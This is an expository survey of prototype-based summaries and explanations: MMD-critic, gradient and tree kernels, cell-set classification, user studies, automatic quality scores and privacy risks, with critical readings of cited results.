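If every group must have a place, the selection needs an objective that does not depend on how many points each group has. Biologists face this problem when they reduce datasets of millions of cells, because a rare cell type may be the one they are looking for. *ICARUS v3, a massively scalable web server for single-cell RNA-seq analysis* describes geometric sketching, which covers the data with boxes of equal volume and samples cells from the boxes. Rare and common cell types that occupy similar volumes then get similar numbers of representatives.

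*Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data* describes a stricter alternative, the minimax criterion, which minimises the greatest distance from any data point to its nearest selected point. Under this criterion, omitting a group at distance D gives an error of at least D, whether the group has a thousand members or one. A lone corrupted record therefore counts as much as a genuine minority. Showing how many data points are nearest to each prototype would at least let readers see which prototypes represent a single record and check whether that record is a mistake.

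## When does a summary explain a model and not only its data?

The selection methods described so far all represent data. People often present the same prototypes as an explanation of a trained model, which is a different claim. A summary may describe a dataset, by showing the kinds of customer a shop has. It may describe how a model groups the data, by showing which customers a credit model processes in nearly the same way. Or it may justify one prediction, by showing that the model that turned down an applicant also turned down the most similar prototype. DEEL's library uses the same algorithms for all three. The user chooses the representation and whether to ask for prototypes of the whole dataset or those closest to one input.

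### Two models, one set of prototypes

The formula for the MMD contains only data points, weights and kernel values. If the kernel compares raw inputs, none of these depends on the model, so the prototypes are the same for any two models trained on the same data.

In the earlier example, the points are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the prototypes are 1 and 6. One model has its decision boundary at 4, between the two groups, and another has it at 1.5. A reader might predict each model's output by giving every point the label of its nearest prototype. This works for all five points with the first model, but with the second it fails at 2, because the nearest prototype, 1, is on the other side of the boundary. The prototypes and their labels are the same for both models, so the reader can't tell from them which boundary a model has.

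Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested whether similarity measures depend on what a model has learned. They ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, first with a trained model and then with a randomly initialised one. A measure fails the test if the two rankings agree. Measures computed on the raw inputs always fail, with a correlation of one, because they don't use the model.

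*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018), to which all three inventors of MMD-critic contributed, describes MMD-critic as a tool for exploring data and states that nobody had extended it to explain a model.

The simplest extension is to run the local kernel on the model's predicted classes instead of the true ones. The model with its boundary at 1.5 predicts the same two classes as in the earlier example of that kernel, so MMD-critic again selects 2. But this uses only the model's final labels, not the computation that produced them.

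### Distances inside a network

A neural network turns an input into a series of internal representations, each a list of numbers, and computes its output from the last one. Applying a kernel to these lists makes two inputs count as similar when the network represents them similarly. For the summary to explain a model, the representations must come from that model. Features from another network can improve a summary of photographs, but the summary still describes the photographs rather than the model under study.

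Hanawa and colleagues compared such measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. They ran the randomisation test and also checked how often the most similar training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. They then merged the original classes at random into two, trained models on the merged classes, and checked how often the most similar example came from the same original class. The table gives average success rates for some of the measures, including two based on gradients.

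| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer is much better than the raw input at finding examples of the same class, but no better at finding the same kind of example within a merged class. A network needs its last layer only to separate the classes, so training can remove much of the variety within them. If it does, a summary of a ten-class model will contain one prototype per class, and the remaining prototypes will be almost arbitrary. That summary describes the last layer accurately, but it won't help someone who wants to know which kinds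 of cat the network handles differently. Using all the layers retains more variety, but also includes layers that may depend little on training.

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of kernel affects how well altered images can be detected. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR10 training photographs and gave them all the same false label, so that the trained network assigned that label to any image with the square. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images, as measured by a given kernel, had been altered. Several kernels identified the altered test images almost perfectly, but the last-layer kernel failed, with a reported precision of 1.65 per cent and recall of 50.61 per cent. Under the usual definitions these figures cannot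 both be right, since the altered and unaltered test sets were the same size, but both are far below the other kernels' results.

Some networks compute their predictions from prototypes. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the usual design for images. The network represents an image as a grid of patches and compares every patch with stored prototypes, which are patches from training images. Each prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and a linear layer converts the activations into class scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), an explanation is a set of pairs, each linking a prototype to a location in the image. The network predicts from these prototypes, so anyone can calculate how much each one adds to a score. But developers have to build the network this way from the start, and its prototypes need not represent the dataset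 as a whole.

### Comparing gradients

A Fisher kernel compares how two examples would change the model. Let g_x be the gradient of the model's log-probability for example x, taken with respect to the model's parameters at their trained values. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve the fit to x. The kernel is

$$k(x,y)=g_x^{\top}I^{-1}g_y ,$$

where the Fisher information matrix I corrects for the different scales of the parameters. Two examples are similar if the same adjustment would improve the fit to both.

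In logistic regression, the gradient for an input x with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p is (y − p)x. Two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels therefore have a negative similarity, while their similarity under a Gaussian kernel would be close to its maximum. The gradient is close to zero for examples the model classifies confidently and correctly. On the decision boundary p is one half, so the gradient is half the size of the input, although Khanna and colleagues state in a caption that it is zero there.

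This kernel cannot usefully summarise a model's own training set. A model fitted by maximum likelihood has an average gradient of zero over its training examples, so their mean embedding is zero and an empty summary matches it perfectly. Khanna and colleagues instead take test or validation examples as the target set and select prototypes from the training set, to find which training examples account for a given set of predictions. Their greedy algorithm is essentially ProtoGreedy with negative weights allowed.

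In the table, the Fisher kernel finds an example of the right class less than a quarter of the time. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training examples with very long gradients, which had the highest similarity to almost everything. Taking the cosine of the gradients removes the effect of length and gives the best results in the table. It does well on the same-class test partly because each gradient depends on the example's label. On the merged classes, where this helps less, it scores only slightly higher than the cosine of all hidden layers (0.753 against 0.738).

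When choosing the first prototype u, the problem with long gradients affects ProtoDash but not Khanna and colleagues' method. Their method maximises μ_P(u)²/k(u, u), and the division cancels the length of u's gradient. ProtoDash maximises μ_P(u) alone, so anyone using it with a Fisher kernel should normalise the kernel first. However, because Khanna and colleagues' method squares μ_P(u), a training example whose gradient points opposite to the mean gradient can score just as well as one aligned with it, and it receives a negative weight. A list of the examples "most responsible" for some predictions can therefore include ones that pushed the model away from those predictions.

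Khanna and colleagues tested the method on a network that misclassified about 1 per cent of the 4s and 9s in the MNIST test set, or roughly 22 images. They removed the training images most responsible for those errors and retrained the network. Accuracy improved with up to 200 images removed and fell at 300, while removing random images generally reduced it. However, they chose the images using errors on the same test set they used to measure the improvement, so some of the gain may not carry over to new digits.

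An experiment on spam by Khanna and colleagues avoids this problem. They set aside 500 correctly labelled emails, flipped 20 per cent of the labels on the remaining 3,637, and selected the training emails responsible for errors on a small, correctly labelled validation set. Checking these emails corrected more false labels than checking emails picked at random or by an earlier influence-based method. This is good evidence that the selected examples affect the model, whether or not they are typical of the data.

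Engel and colleagues use gradients of the network's outputs rather than of its log-probability, so their neural tangent kernel needs no labels. They fitted a linear classifier to the kernel values and checked whether it ranked test inputs by confidence in the same order as the original network. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.88, so the two models ordered roughly 85 to 94 per cent of input pairs the same way. For one image network, the correlation was 0.78 with this kernel and 0.63 with the last-layer kernel.

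The linear classifier's score is a sum of contributions from all the training examples, and Engel and colleagues found that no small group of examples dominated the sum. They conclude that showing only the few examples with the largest contributions can mislead. The same objection applies to justifying a prediction by its nearest prototypes, which may account for only a tiny part of it.

### Trees that share leaves

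A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point called a leaf, and the forest outputs the average of the values stored at the leaves the input reaches. A natural measure of similarity between two inputs is therefore the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Tan and colleagues used this measure in 2020 to select prototypes, which they called tree space prototypes and also tested with people.

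Suppose a forest has three trees that each make one split. Two split the five points at 4, and the third splits them at 1.5. The points 0 and 1 fall in the same leaf in all three trees, 1 and 2 in two trees, and 2 and 6 in one. A Gaussian kernel makes 1 equally similar to 0 and 2, but the forest makes 1 more similar to 0 because the third tree separates 1 from 2.

The measure needs no bandwidth and no common scale for the columns, so it suits tables with mixed types of data. It is also a valid kernel. Its squared MMD is the squared difference between the share of the data and the share of the summary in each leaf, summed over the leaves of each tree and averaged over the trees. A low value means that the prototypes are spread over the forest's leaves in nearly the same proportions as the data.

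Existing methods mostly use the measure with K-medoids instead. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, compared three such algorithms by fidelity, the share of test inputs whose nearest prototype has the label the forest predicts. On six datasets, the standard versions scored between 76 and 100 per cent. Prototypes had significantly higher fidelity overall than simpler models trained to imitate the forest, such as logistic regression. The prototypes have an advantage in this comparison, though, because finding the nearest one requires running the input through the forest, while logistic regression uses only the original columns.

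### Which features do an input and its prototype share?

Even a well-chosen prototype may have dozens of features, and a reader can't tell which matter. In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) address this problem with SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They compute the scores for the input and its nearest prototype, square them, and rescale each set to sum to one. They then multiply the two values for each feature and highlight the features whose product is above average.

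The paper's example is an apple described by seven features, of which it highlights size, sweetness and ripeness. Applying the paper's formula to its published scores gives products of about 0.013 for size, 0.049 for sweetness and 0.234 for ripeness, with an average of 0.042 over all seven features. By this calculation, size should not be highlighted, because its product is below the average.

A highlighted feature matters to both predictions, but its values in the two cases can differ. In a diabetes dataset, the method highlights glucose for a patient with a level of 100 and a prototype with a level of 171. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so a feature can count as shared even when it supports the predicted class in one case and opposes it in the other. A display should show both values and both signs beside each highlighted feature.

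Karolczak and Stefanowski also use feature importance when choosing the prototypes. They add the sum of the products, multiplied by a constant β, to the distance that K-medoids minimises. They want prototypes with more varied important features. But the sum is large when an input and its prototype share important features, so minimising it should discourage sharing. In their results, sharing tends to rise with β, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

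In the 2025 study, the change improved nearest-prototype accuracy in all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. However, the study used the β with the highest accuracy, and β = 0 gives the original method, so the new method was unlikely to do worse. The 2026 study measured fidelity instead, with mixed results. With SHAP scores, fidelity rose in seven of the 18 combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in three. The highlighting is a reasonable aid to reading, but there is little evidence that the new objective selects prototypes that represent the model better.

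### A classifier whose score is an average

In one setting, a small MMD guarantees that a summary preserves a model's prediction. *Transparent Single-Cell Set Classification with Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Shan, Ranek and colleagues, 2022) classifies blood or tissue samples, each containing up to hundreds of thousands of cells. Instruments measure several proteins in every cell, and the classifier predicts a property of the whole sample, such as whether the pregnant woman it came from has pre-eclampsia. Each input to the classifier is therefore a dataset.

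The classifier gives each cell x a score f(x) + b and averages the scores. If P is the full sample, its total score is

$$s(P)=b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)=b+\langle f,\mu_P\rangle .$$

Now replace the sample with m selected cells, each with weight 1/m, and call this summary S. The constant b cancels, and the general error bound, applied to the model's own scoring function f, gives

$$|s(S)-s(P)|=|\langle f,\mu_S-\mu_P\rangle|\le\|f\|\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

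If the right-hand side is smaller than |s(P)|, the score cannot change sign, so the predicted class stays the same.

Both factors are easy to compute here. Shan and colleagues approximate the Gaussian kernel with 2,000 sine and cosine features, so ‖f‖ is the length of a vector of 2,000 coefficients and the MMD is the distance between two average feature vectors. Once the classifier is trained, one can also calculate the exact change in the score. The bound is more useful before then, when a laboratory is choosing which cells to keep, because a single MMD limits the change for every later classifier up to a given norm.

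The bound can still be too loose to guarantee that the summary gives the same class as the full data, even when the two agree. For the earlier function that equals 1 on the right-hand group of the five points and 0 on the left, the bound was 0.34. With b set to −0.3, the full score is 0.1 and the summary by 1 and 6 scores 0.2. Both scores give the same class, but the bound is larger than either of them.

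Shan and colleagues selected 200 cells per sample by kernel herding and compared the results with those from 200 random cells and from CytoSet, a deep network that also received 200 cells. The table shows classification accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Herding | Random cells | CytoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV vaccine trials | 90.7 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Pre-eclampsia | 63.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| COVID-19 severity | 86.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

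The linear classifier, with about 2,000 parameters, matched CytoSet, which has 80,000 to 330,000. On the vaccine data, its accuracy levelled off at about 50 cells per sample. Herding clearly outperformed random selection on that dataset, but its advantage was much smaller on the COVID-19 data. The datasets are small, with 96 samples in the vaccine data and 23 women in the pre-eclampsia data. The experiment also measures accuracy rather than the change in each sample's score, so it supports the bound only indirectly.

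Each cell's contribution to the prediction is exact because the total is an average. Shan and colleagues grouped the cells into ten clusters and found that one cluster, a type of T cell with a strongly negative score, was more common in healthy women, as an earlier study had suggested. The p-value was 0.038, but they had picked the cluster because of its score, which weakens the result.

Herding chooses cells to represent the sample without using f, so they may not be the cells that matter most to the prediction. It can omit a rare cell type with extreme scores. If 1 per cent of the cells score 50 higher than the rest, leaving them out lowers the total by 0.5. The bound allows for this error because a function with such scores has a large norm, but a reader would not find the reason for the prediction in the selected cells.

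### Why ordinary classifiers lack this guarantee

A typical image classifier takes one image at a time and never uses the average of a dataset. A summary of many images can at most preserve the classifier's average output over them, and only if the output function has a small RKHS norm.

A network's output function is unlikely to lie in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. Functions in that space are infinitely smooth, while many networks use piecewise-linear units, which create sharp corners in the output. For a finite set of distinct images, some function in the RKHS does match the network's outputs, but if two nearly identical images receive very different outputs, its norm is huge and the bound is useless.

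A kernel taken from the model can restore the bound on averages. A network's class score, before its conversion to a probability, is usually a linear function of the last hidden layer. With a linear kernel on that layer, the score's norm is at most the length of the weight vector for that class. The leaf-sharing kernel also bounds the norm of a random forest's output. If each tree has 100 leaves with values between 0 and 1, that norm is at most 10, so an MMD of 0.02 keeps the summary's average prediction within 0.2 of the data's.

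But a summary can preserve the average prediction without explaining individual predictions. Suppose a network gives half the images a score of 5 and the other half −5. A single image with a score of 0 can match the average exactly, even though its score favours neither class and all the other scores strongly favour one. For ordinary classifiers, a claim that prototypes explain individual predictions needs direct evidence, such as high fidelity on new inputs.

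## Do these summaries help people?

The main direct evidence that people benefit from MMD-based summaries is a small pilot experiment in the 2016 paper on MMD-critic. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if users can predict its results correctly and efficiently, so they measured people's accuracy and speed on a sorting task.

### The MMD-critic pilot

Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph from one of the groups. Participants had to say which group the new photograph came from, so a random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The experiment compared four ways of showing the groups: 100 photographs of each, prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, and a random sample. The last three used the same number of photographs, so criticisms took the place of some prototypes.

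Every participant worked under all four conditions. The order of the conditions varied between participants according to a balanced Latin square, so that practice would not favour any condition. Each person answered 21 questions, the first three of which were practice. The paper reports four participants, all men, while Kim and colleagues' slides report three. Four people would have produced 72 scored answers, or about 18 per condition.

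| Condition | Correct, per cent (SD) | Minutes per question (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5 (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75 (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random sample | 55 (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| All images | 56 (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

A small random sample was as useful as hundreds of photographs and took participants less time. Average accuracy was higher in both conditions with prototypes. In a survey afterwards, participants preferred prototypes with criticisms to the random sample and to the full set. One commented that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes.

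### Why the pilot cannot show that criticisms help

The gap between prototypes with criticisms and prototypes alone is 12.5 percentage points, or about two answers in 18. Judging by the standard deviations, one person may account for it. These presumably measure the spread between participants' scores, because individual right-or-wrong answers averaging 87.5 per cent would have a standard deviation of 33 points rather than 20. If four people averaged 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 41, one of them must have scored at most about 15 per cent, no better than guessing, while the other three averaged about 95. If there were only three participants, the lowest score was at most about 28 per cent.

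If we treat the two conditions as independent, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 23 points. Even the 31.5-point gap between prototypes with criticisms and all the images is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence from so few people. If participants vary as much as they did in the pilot, a study would need about 100 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 12.5-point difference.

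Participants took about a third longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone. They gave 0.64 correct answers a minute with criticisms and 0.72 without. If the definition of interpretability includes efficiency, neither condition is clearly better.

A larger version of the same experiment would still lack an important control group, one that sees the same prototypes but with randomly chosen photographs in place of MMD-critic's criticisms. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that participants might have done just as well with random criticisms. The pilot also had no condition with prototypes from K-medoids or another simple method, so it cannot show that the MMD was responsible for any benefit.

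Random controls matter because people can improve even with an uninformative aid. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Some saw the two most similar examples, others saw a heatmap of the words that influenced a model, and others saw a heatmap that highlighted random words. All three aids reliably improved people's decisions. Without the random heatmap, a researcher could have credited the whole improvement to what the explanations revealed about the model.

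Kim and colleagues called the results of their pilot study preliminary and planned a larger one. A limited search of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no larger or preregistered test of MMD-critic, and none of ProtoDash, whose expert checks did not measure understanding. Researchers still rely on the pilot; *SAMOSA* (2025), for example, a paper on choosing which data to label, cites it to support the value of criticisms.

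### Studies of examples chosen in other ways

Later experiments used examples chosen by other methods, so they can show whether examples help people, but they do not test whether the MMD is a good way to choose them.

Tan and colleagues found that participants predicted a tree ensemble's output more accurately with their tree space prototypes than with Shapley values, the feature scores behind SHAP. This is evidence for showing examples instead of feature scores, but they selected the prototypes using a distance based on the trees, not MMD.

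Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested prototypes as a way to explain a program that drives a simulated racing car. Their method trains a network to find one representative point for each action, such as braking, and shows the real game state nearest to it. It does not use the MMD. One group of 25 people saw these prototypes, and another 25 read a short text saying no explanation was available. Everyone then looked at 20 driving situations and rated how safely the car would behave.

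The car safely handled the ten situations from the ordinary game but failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles. The two groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary situations. For the unfamiliar ones, the group with prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings. The paper reports this difference without a significance test.

In this design, unfamiliar scenery always meant failure. A participant could do well by noticing that a road looked unlike the prototypes, without understanding how the program chose its actions. Noticing this would still help someone supervising the car, but a few random frames from the ordinary game might have worked equally well. Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated hand-picked prototypes slightly higher, except for acceleration, where the ratings were about equal.

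*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) is the study closest to a test of selection. It asked 98 people to judge whether a network had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each of the 36 test images appeared with three training images from the class the network had predicted, and half of the predictions were wrong. One group saw the training images most similar to the test image. The other saw images close to the typical form of the predicted digit. The researchers computed this form as the median of each pixel over the class, and when measuring closeness to it, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that mattered most to the network's prediction.

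| Measure | Most similar images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Seconds per image | 15.68 | 12.93 |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |

Accuracy improves by a little under half a standard deviation. A plausible explanation is that when a network mistakes one digit for another, the most similar images in the wrong class are often odd ones that make the mistake look reasonable, while typical ones make the mismatch easier to see. The only information the ranking formula uses about the test image is its predicted class, so the chosen examples act much like prototypes of that class.

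This is encouraging for prototype selection, but a pixel-wise median represents a class by its centre, while an MMD summary is also meant to cover the variety within it. The experiment does not show whether covering that variety would help. The two groups gave the examples similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, so a survey alone would not have detected the benefit.

Tables of data are harder to compare by eye. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the prices of similar ones. Suppose a similar house is priced at $500,000, but is 500 square feet smaller than the one being valued and three miles closer to the centre. If an extra thousand square feet adds $20,000 and each mile from the centre lowers the price by $5,000, the house being valued should be worth about $495,000. (The paper's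 version of this calculation has a sign error and gives $505,000.) Their method makes these adjustments one attribute at a time, using price changes taken from the model. Participants estimated values more accurately with the adjusted examples than with plain ones. The experiment tested how to present similar cases rather than how to select prototypes, but it suggests that people have trouble using even a well-chosen record when it differs from their own case in many ways.

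Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which comparative examples exposed an AI system's limitations better than normative ones, which show what is usual. This gives some indirect support to the idea behind criticisms, although the earlier work didn't use a witness function to select its examples.

### The psychological case for examples

Karolczak and Stefanowski give a psychological argument for prototypes in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, their paper on explaining models of tabular data. They start from Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify an object by comparing it with a mental picture of a typical member of the category. Doctors, for example, diagnose partly by comparing a patient with their memory of how an illness usually looks. A classifier instead draws a boundary between categories, which people find hard to imagine. A prototype gives them an example they can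 compare directly with the object.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also use Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Feature scores require slow thinking because the reader has to weigh many numbers against one another. People can recognise a resemblance quickly and save the slower analysis for cases that look wrong. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a mismatch between the model's prototype and the user's mental picture would prompt this closer look.

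Recognising an example quickly can also mislead people. In Ford and Keane's experiment, the examples that most resembled the test image made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves write that the claimed cognitive benefits are "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They add that most evaluations rely too much on user satisfaction and too little on how well people perform a task.

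The psychology behind the argument is also not fully settled. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024) describes a rival account, exemplar theory, in which people store no summary of a category. Instead, they compare a new object with the individual members they remember, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. Exemplar models have predicted behaviour in laboratory experiments very well. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) proposes a model that can behave like either a prototype or an exemplar model, and tests it against an experiment in which 16 people learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories. On average, people classified the prototypes and ordinary members correctly from early on, and their accuracy improved with practice. Someone who looks briefly at a summary is probably more like a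 participant early in the experiment than one near the end.

Exemplar theory offers an argument for MMD selection in particular. Suppose a person judges how well an object t fits a category by its average similarity to the members. If the person's sense of similarity matches the kernel, that average is μ_P(t), the category's mean embedding at t. Someone who has seen only the prototypes would use μ_S(t) instead. The error bound for averages, applied to the function k(t, ·), which has norm 1 under a Gaussian kernel, gives

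$$|\mu_S(t)-\mu_P(t)|\le \mathrm{MMD}.$$

A summary with a small MMD for each category would therefore lead this person to nearly the same judgements as the full data. On the points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 1 and 6 as prototypes, the bound is 0.304, and the largest actual difference at a data point is 0.179. The argument depends on the kernel matching the reader's sense of similarity, which researchers could test by asking people to rate how similar pairs of examples are.

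There is some evidence about which examples people would choose. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach someone about an imaginary species. Each species varied continuously between two different-looking creatures. With one picture, people most often chose the midpoint, though only in 26 per cent of trials. With two, they most often chose the two extremes, and with three, the extremes and the midpoint.

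Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several selection rules, using image features from two neural networks. Choosing the individually most typical pictures matched people poorly. The best matches came from a rule that favours sets in which every category member is near some chosen picture, used either alone or with a reward for variety. This rule is essentially K-medoids with similarities in place of distances. An MMD summary would probably differ from the popular choices too. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of at least 0.25, the best equal-weight pair lies about a fifth to a quarter of the way in from each end, whereas people seem to prefer showing how far a category extends. The experiment did not test whether learners did better with the extremes.

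People can also recognise typical and untypical images. Carlini and colleagues had 400 evaluators assess more than 100,000 images, and the evaluators' choices of best and worst mostly agreed with automatic scores of how well the dataset represents each image. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) asked people to edit images that a model had misclassified. It used MMD-critic's prototypes only to measure how typical the edited images were, and did not test whether seeing the prototypes helped. According to Ford and Keane, participants often made larger changes than automatic methods do, and their edited images were closer to the class prototypes. Both findings support the idea that people find typical examples natural, but neither study measured what people learn from them.

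### Scoring prototypes without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to measure prototype quality automatically. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Sae-Chew and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProtoScore, which averages nine scores with equal weight. It is designed for networks that encode each input as a short list of numbers, compare that list with stored prototypes and can decode a prototype back into a readable input. ProtoScore groups each class's encoded data into clusters, assigns a prototype to each cluster, and then computes the scores.

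| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | how often the model gives a data point and its prototype the same prediction |
| Consistency | how little the prototypes change when the model is trained again |
| Continuity | how little a point's nearest prototype changes when noise is added |
| Contrastivity | the average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | how clearly prototypes belong to their own clusters |
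| Compactness | how few prototypes there are |
| Confidence | how close data points are to their nearest prototype |
| Input completeness | the share of clusters with a prototype near the centre |
| Cohesion of latent space | how well separated the clusters are |

Monke and colleagues applied ProtoScore to two methods for explaining heartbeat recordings, training five models with each. One method's totals ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 and the other's from 0.56 to 0.64. Four of the second method's five models scored exactly zero on input completeness, meaning no cluster had a prototype near its centre. Their totals were still between 0.56 and 0.61 because they scored high on other measures. Anyone using these prototypes to learn what the recordings look like would need to see the input completeness score as well as the total.

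Some of the scores also depend on choices unrelated to the prototypes. Confidence is the exponential of minus an average distance. Doubling every distance inside the network would therefore lower a score of 0.67 to 0.45, even though each point would keep the same nearest prototype. Cohesion of latent space describes the network's clusters and would be the same for any set of prototypes. Compactness is 1 for one prototype and about 0.49 for ten. Monke and colleagues chose this scale so that ten would count as mediocre, and did not base it on tests of how many prototypes people can use.

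ProtoScore does not measure whether an explanation suits its audience or makes sense given what people already know, because both require user studies. A set of heartbeat prototypes would get the same scores whether it was shown to a cardiologist who could read it or an engineer who could not. Monke and colleagues present the tool as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, not as a replacement for those tests. ProtoScore also cannot directly evaluate an MMD-critic summary of raw data, because such a summary has no encoder or decoder.

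An earlier automatic comparison, *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020), did include kernel methods. It tested K-medoids, MMD selection and ProtoDash on rotated handwritten digits. K-medoids produced the most representative prototypes, while ProtoDash's were generally less representative and more diverse. The MMD prototypes included a 4 with a closed top, which someone who had seen only the K-medoids prototypes might not have expected. We can't tell from these scores which method is best for people, because whether representative or diverse examples help more depends on what the reader needs to do.

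### How much can a reader take in?

A summary only helps if people can read it, which depends on how many prototypes it has and how large each one is. There is little evidence on how many prototypes work best for readers. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) reports that experts looking at a credit-loan dataset found two prototypes too few and preferred three or four. An equal-weight summary can need far more than that, at least 50, before including a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data reduces its error.

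Karolczak and Stefanowski cite the estimate that working memory holds about seven items, give or take two, and warn that many methods produce far more prototypes than that. The estimate is at best a rough guide, because prototypes on a page stay in view and readers don't have to remember them all at once. Karolczak and Stefanowski want experiments that measure how accuracy and response time change with the number of prototypes, so that designers could base a limit on evidence.

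The number of columns in each record may be the bigger obstacle. People can take in a photograph with a million pixels at a glance, but they have to read a table row one value at a time. With ten prototypes of 500 columns each, they would have 5,000 values to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer to show parts of records, each made up of a few related features with a range of values. For example, one part could describe a flat of at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre and built in 2020 or later, which people could recognise as luxury property. They acknowledge that very few existing networks can find such parts in tables.

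A simpler approach is to select whole records with MMD-critic or ProtoDash and display only a few columns. But the kernel compares records on all the columns, so two prototypes may differ only in the hidden ones, and the reader can't see why both are there. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the important columns before selecting the records, provided they tell the reader which columns were left out.

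### Showing real people's records

Prototypes are useful partly because they are real data points, but when the data describe people, each prototype is a person's record. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 articles on the conflict between privacy and explanation. They found attacks that use explanations to work out whether a person's record was in the training data or to reconstruct that data. They also note that example-based explanations can breach privacy just by displaying data points.

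In that case an attacker doesn't need to infer that a record was in the dataset, because the summary shows it. Even with names removed, someone who knows a neighbour's age, occupation and postcode could recognise the neighbour's row in a hospital's summary and read the diagnosis. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn of this kind of linkage and of the legal risks under European data-protection law. The danger is greatest for unusual people, whose combination of details may be unique, so criticisms, and prototypes of very small groups, are likely to expose more than prototypes of common groups.

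Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes, which resemble the data but do not copy any real record. But generating new points does not by itself protect anyone's privacy. Under a Gaussian kernel with a small bandwidth, an isolated record creates a peak in the mean embedding almost exactly where the record lies, so a method that moves a synthetic prototype to the nearest peak can reproduce the record almost perfectly.

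For this reason they want synthetic prototypes to come with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data has only a small effect on the probability of any output. The mean embedding is a reasonable starting point. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing one of n records moves the embedding by at most √2/n, so in a large dataset a little random noise can hide any individual while leaving large groups visible. The same noise hides isolated records, since each contributes only 1/n to the embedding, so a private summary has to give up many of the rare cases that criticisms are meant to reveal.

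Synthetic records also lose some of the value of real ones. A doctor can look up a real patient's history to find out why the case is unusual, but can't do this for a synthetic patient, whose record may also combine details that never occur together. Real prototypes may still be the better choice when readers already have permission to see the data, as a hospital's own auditors might.
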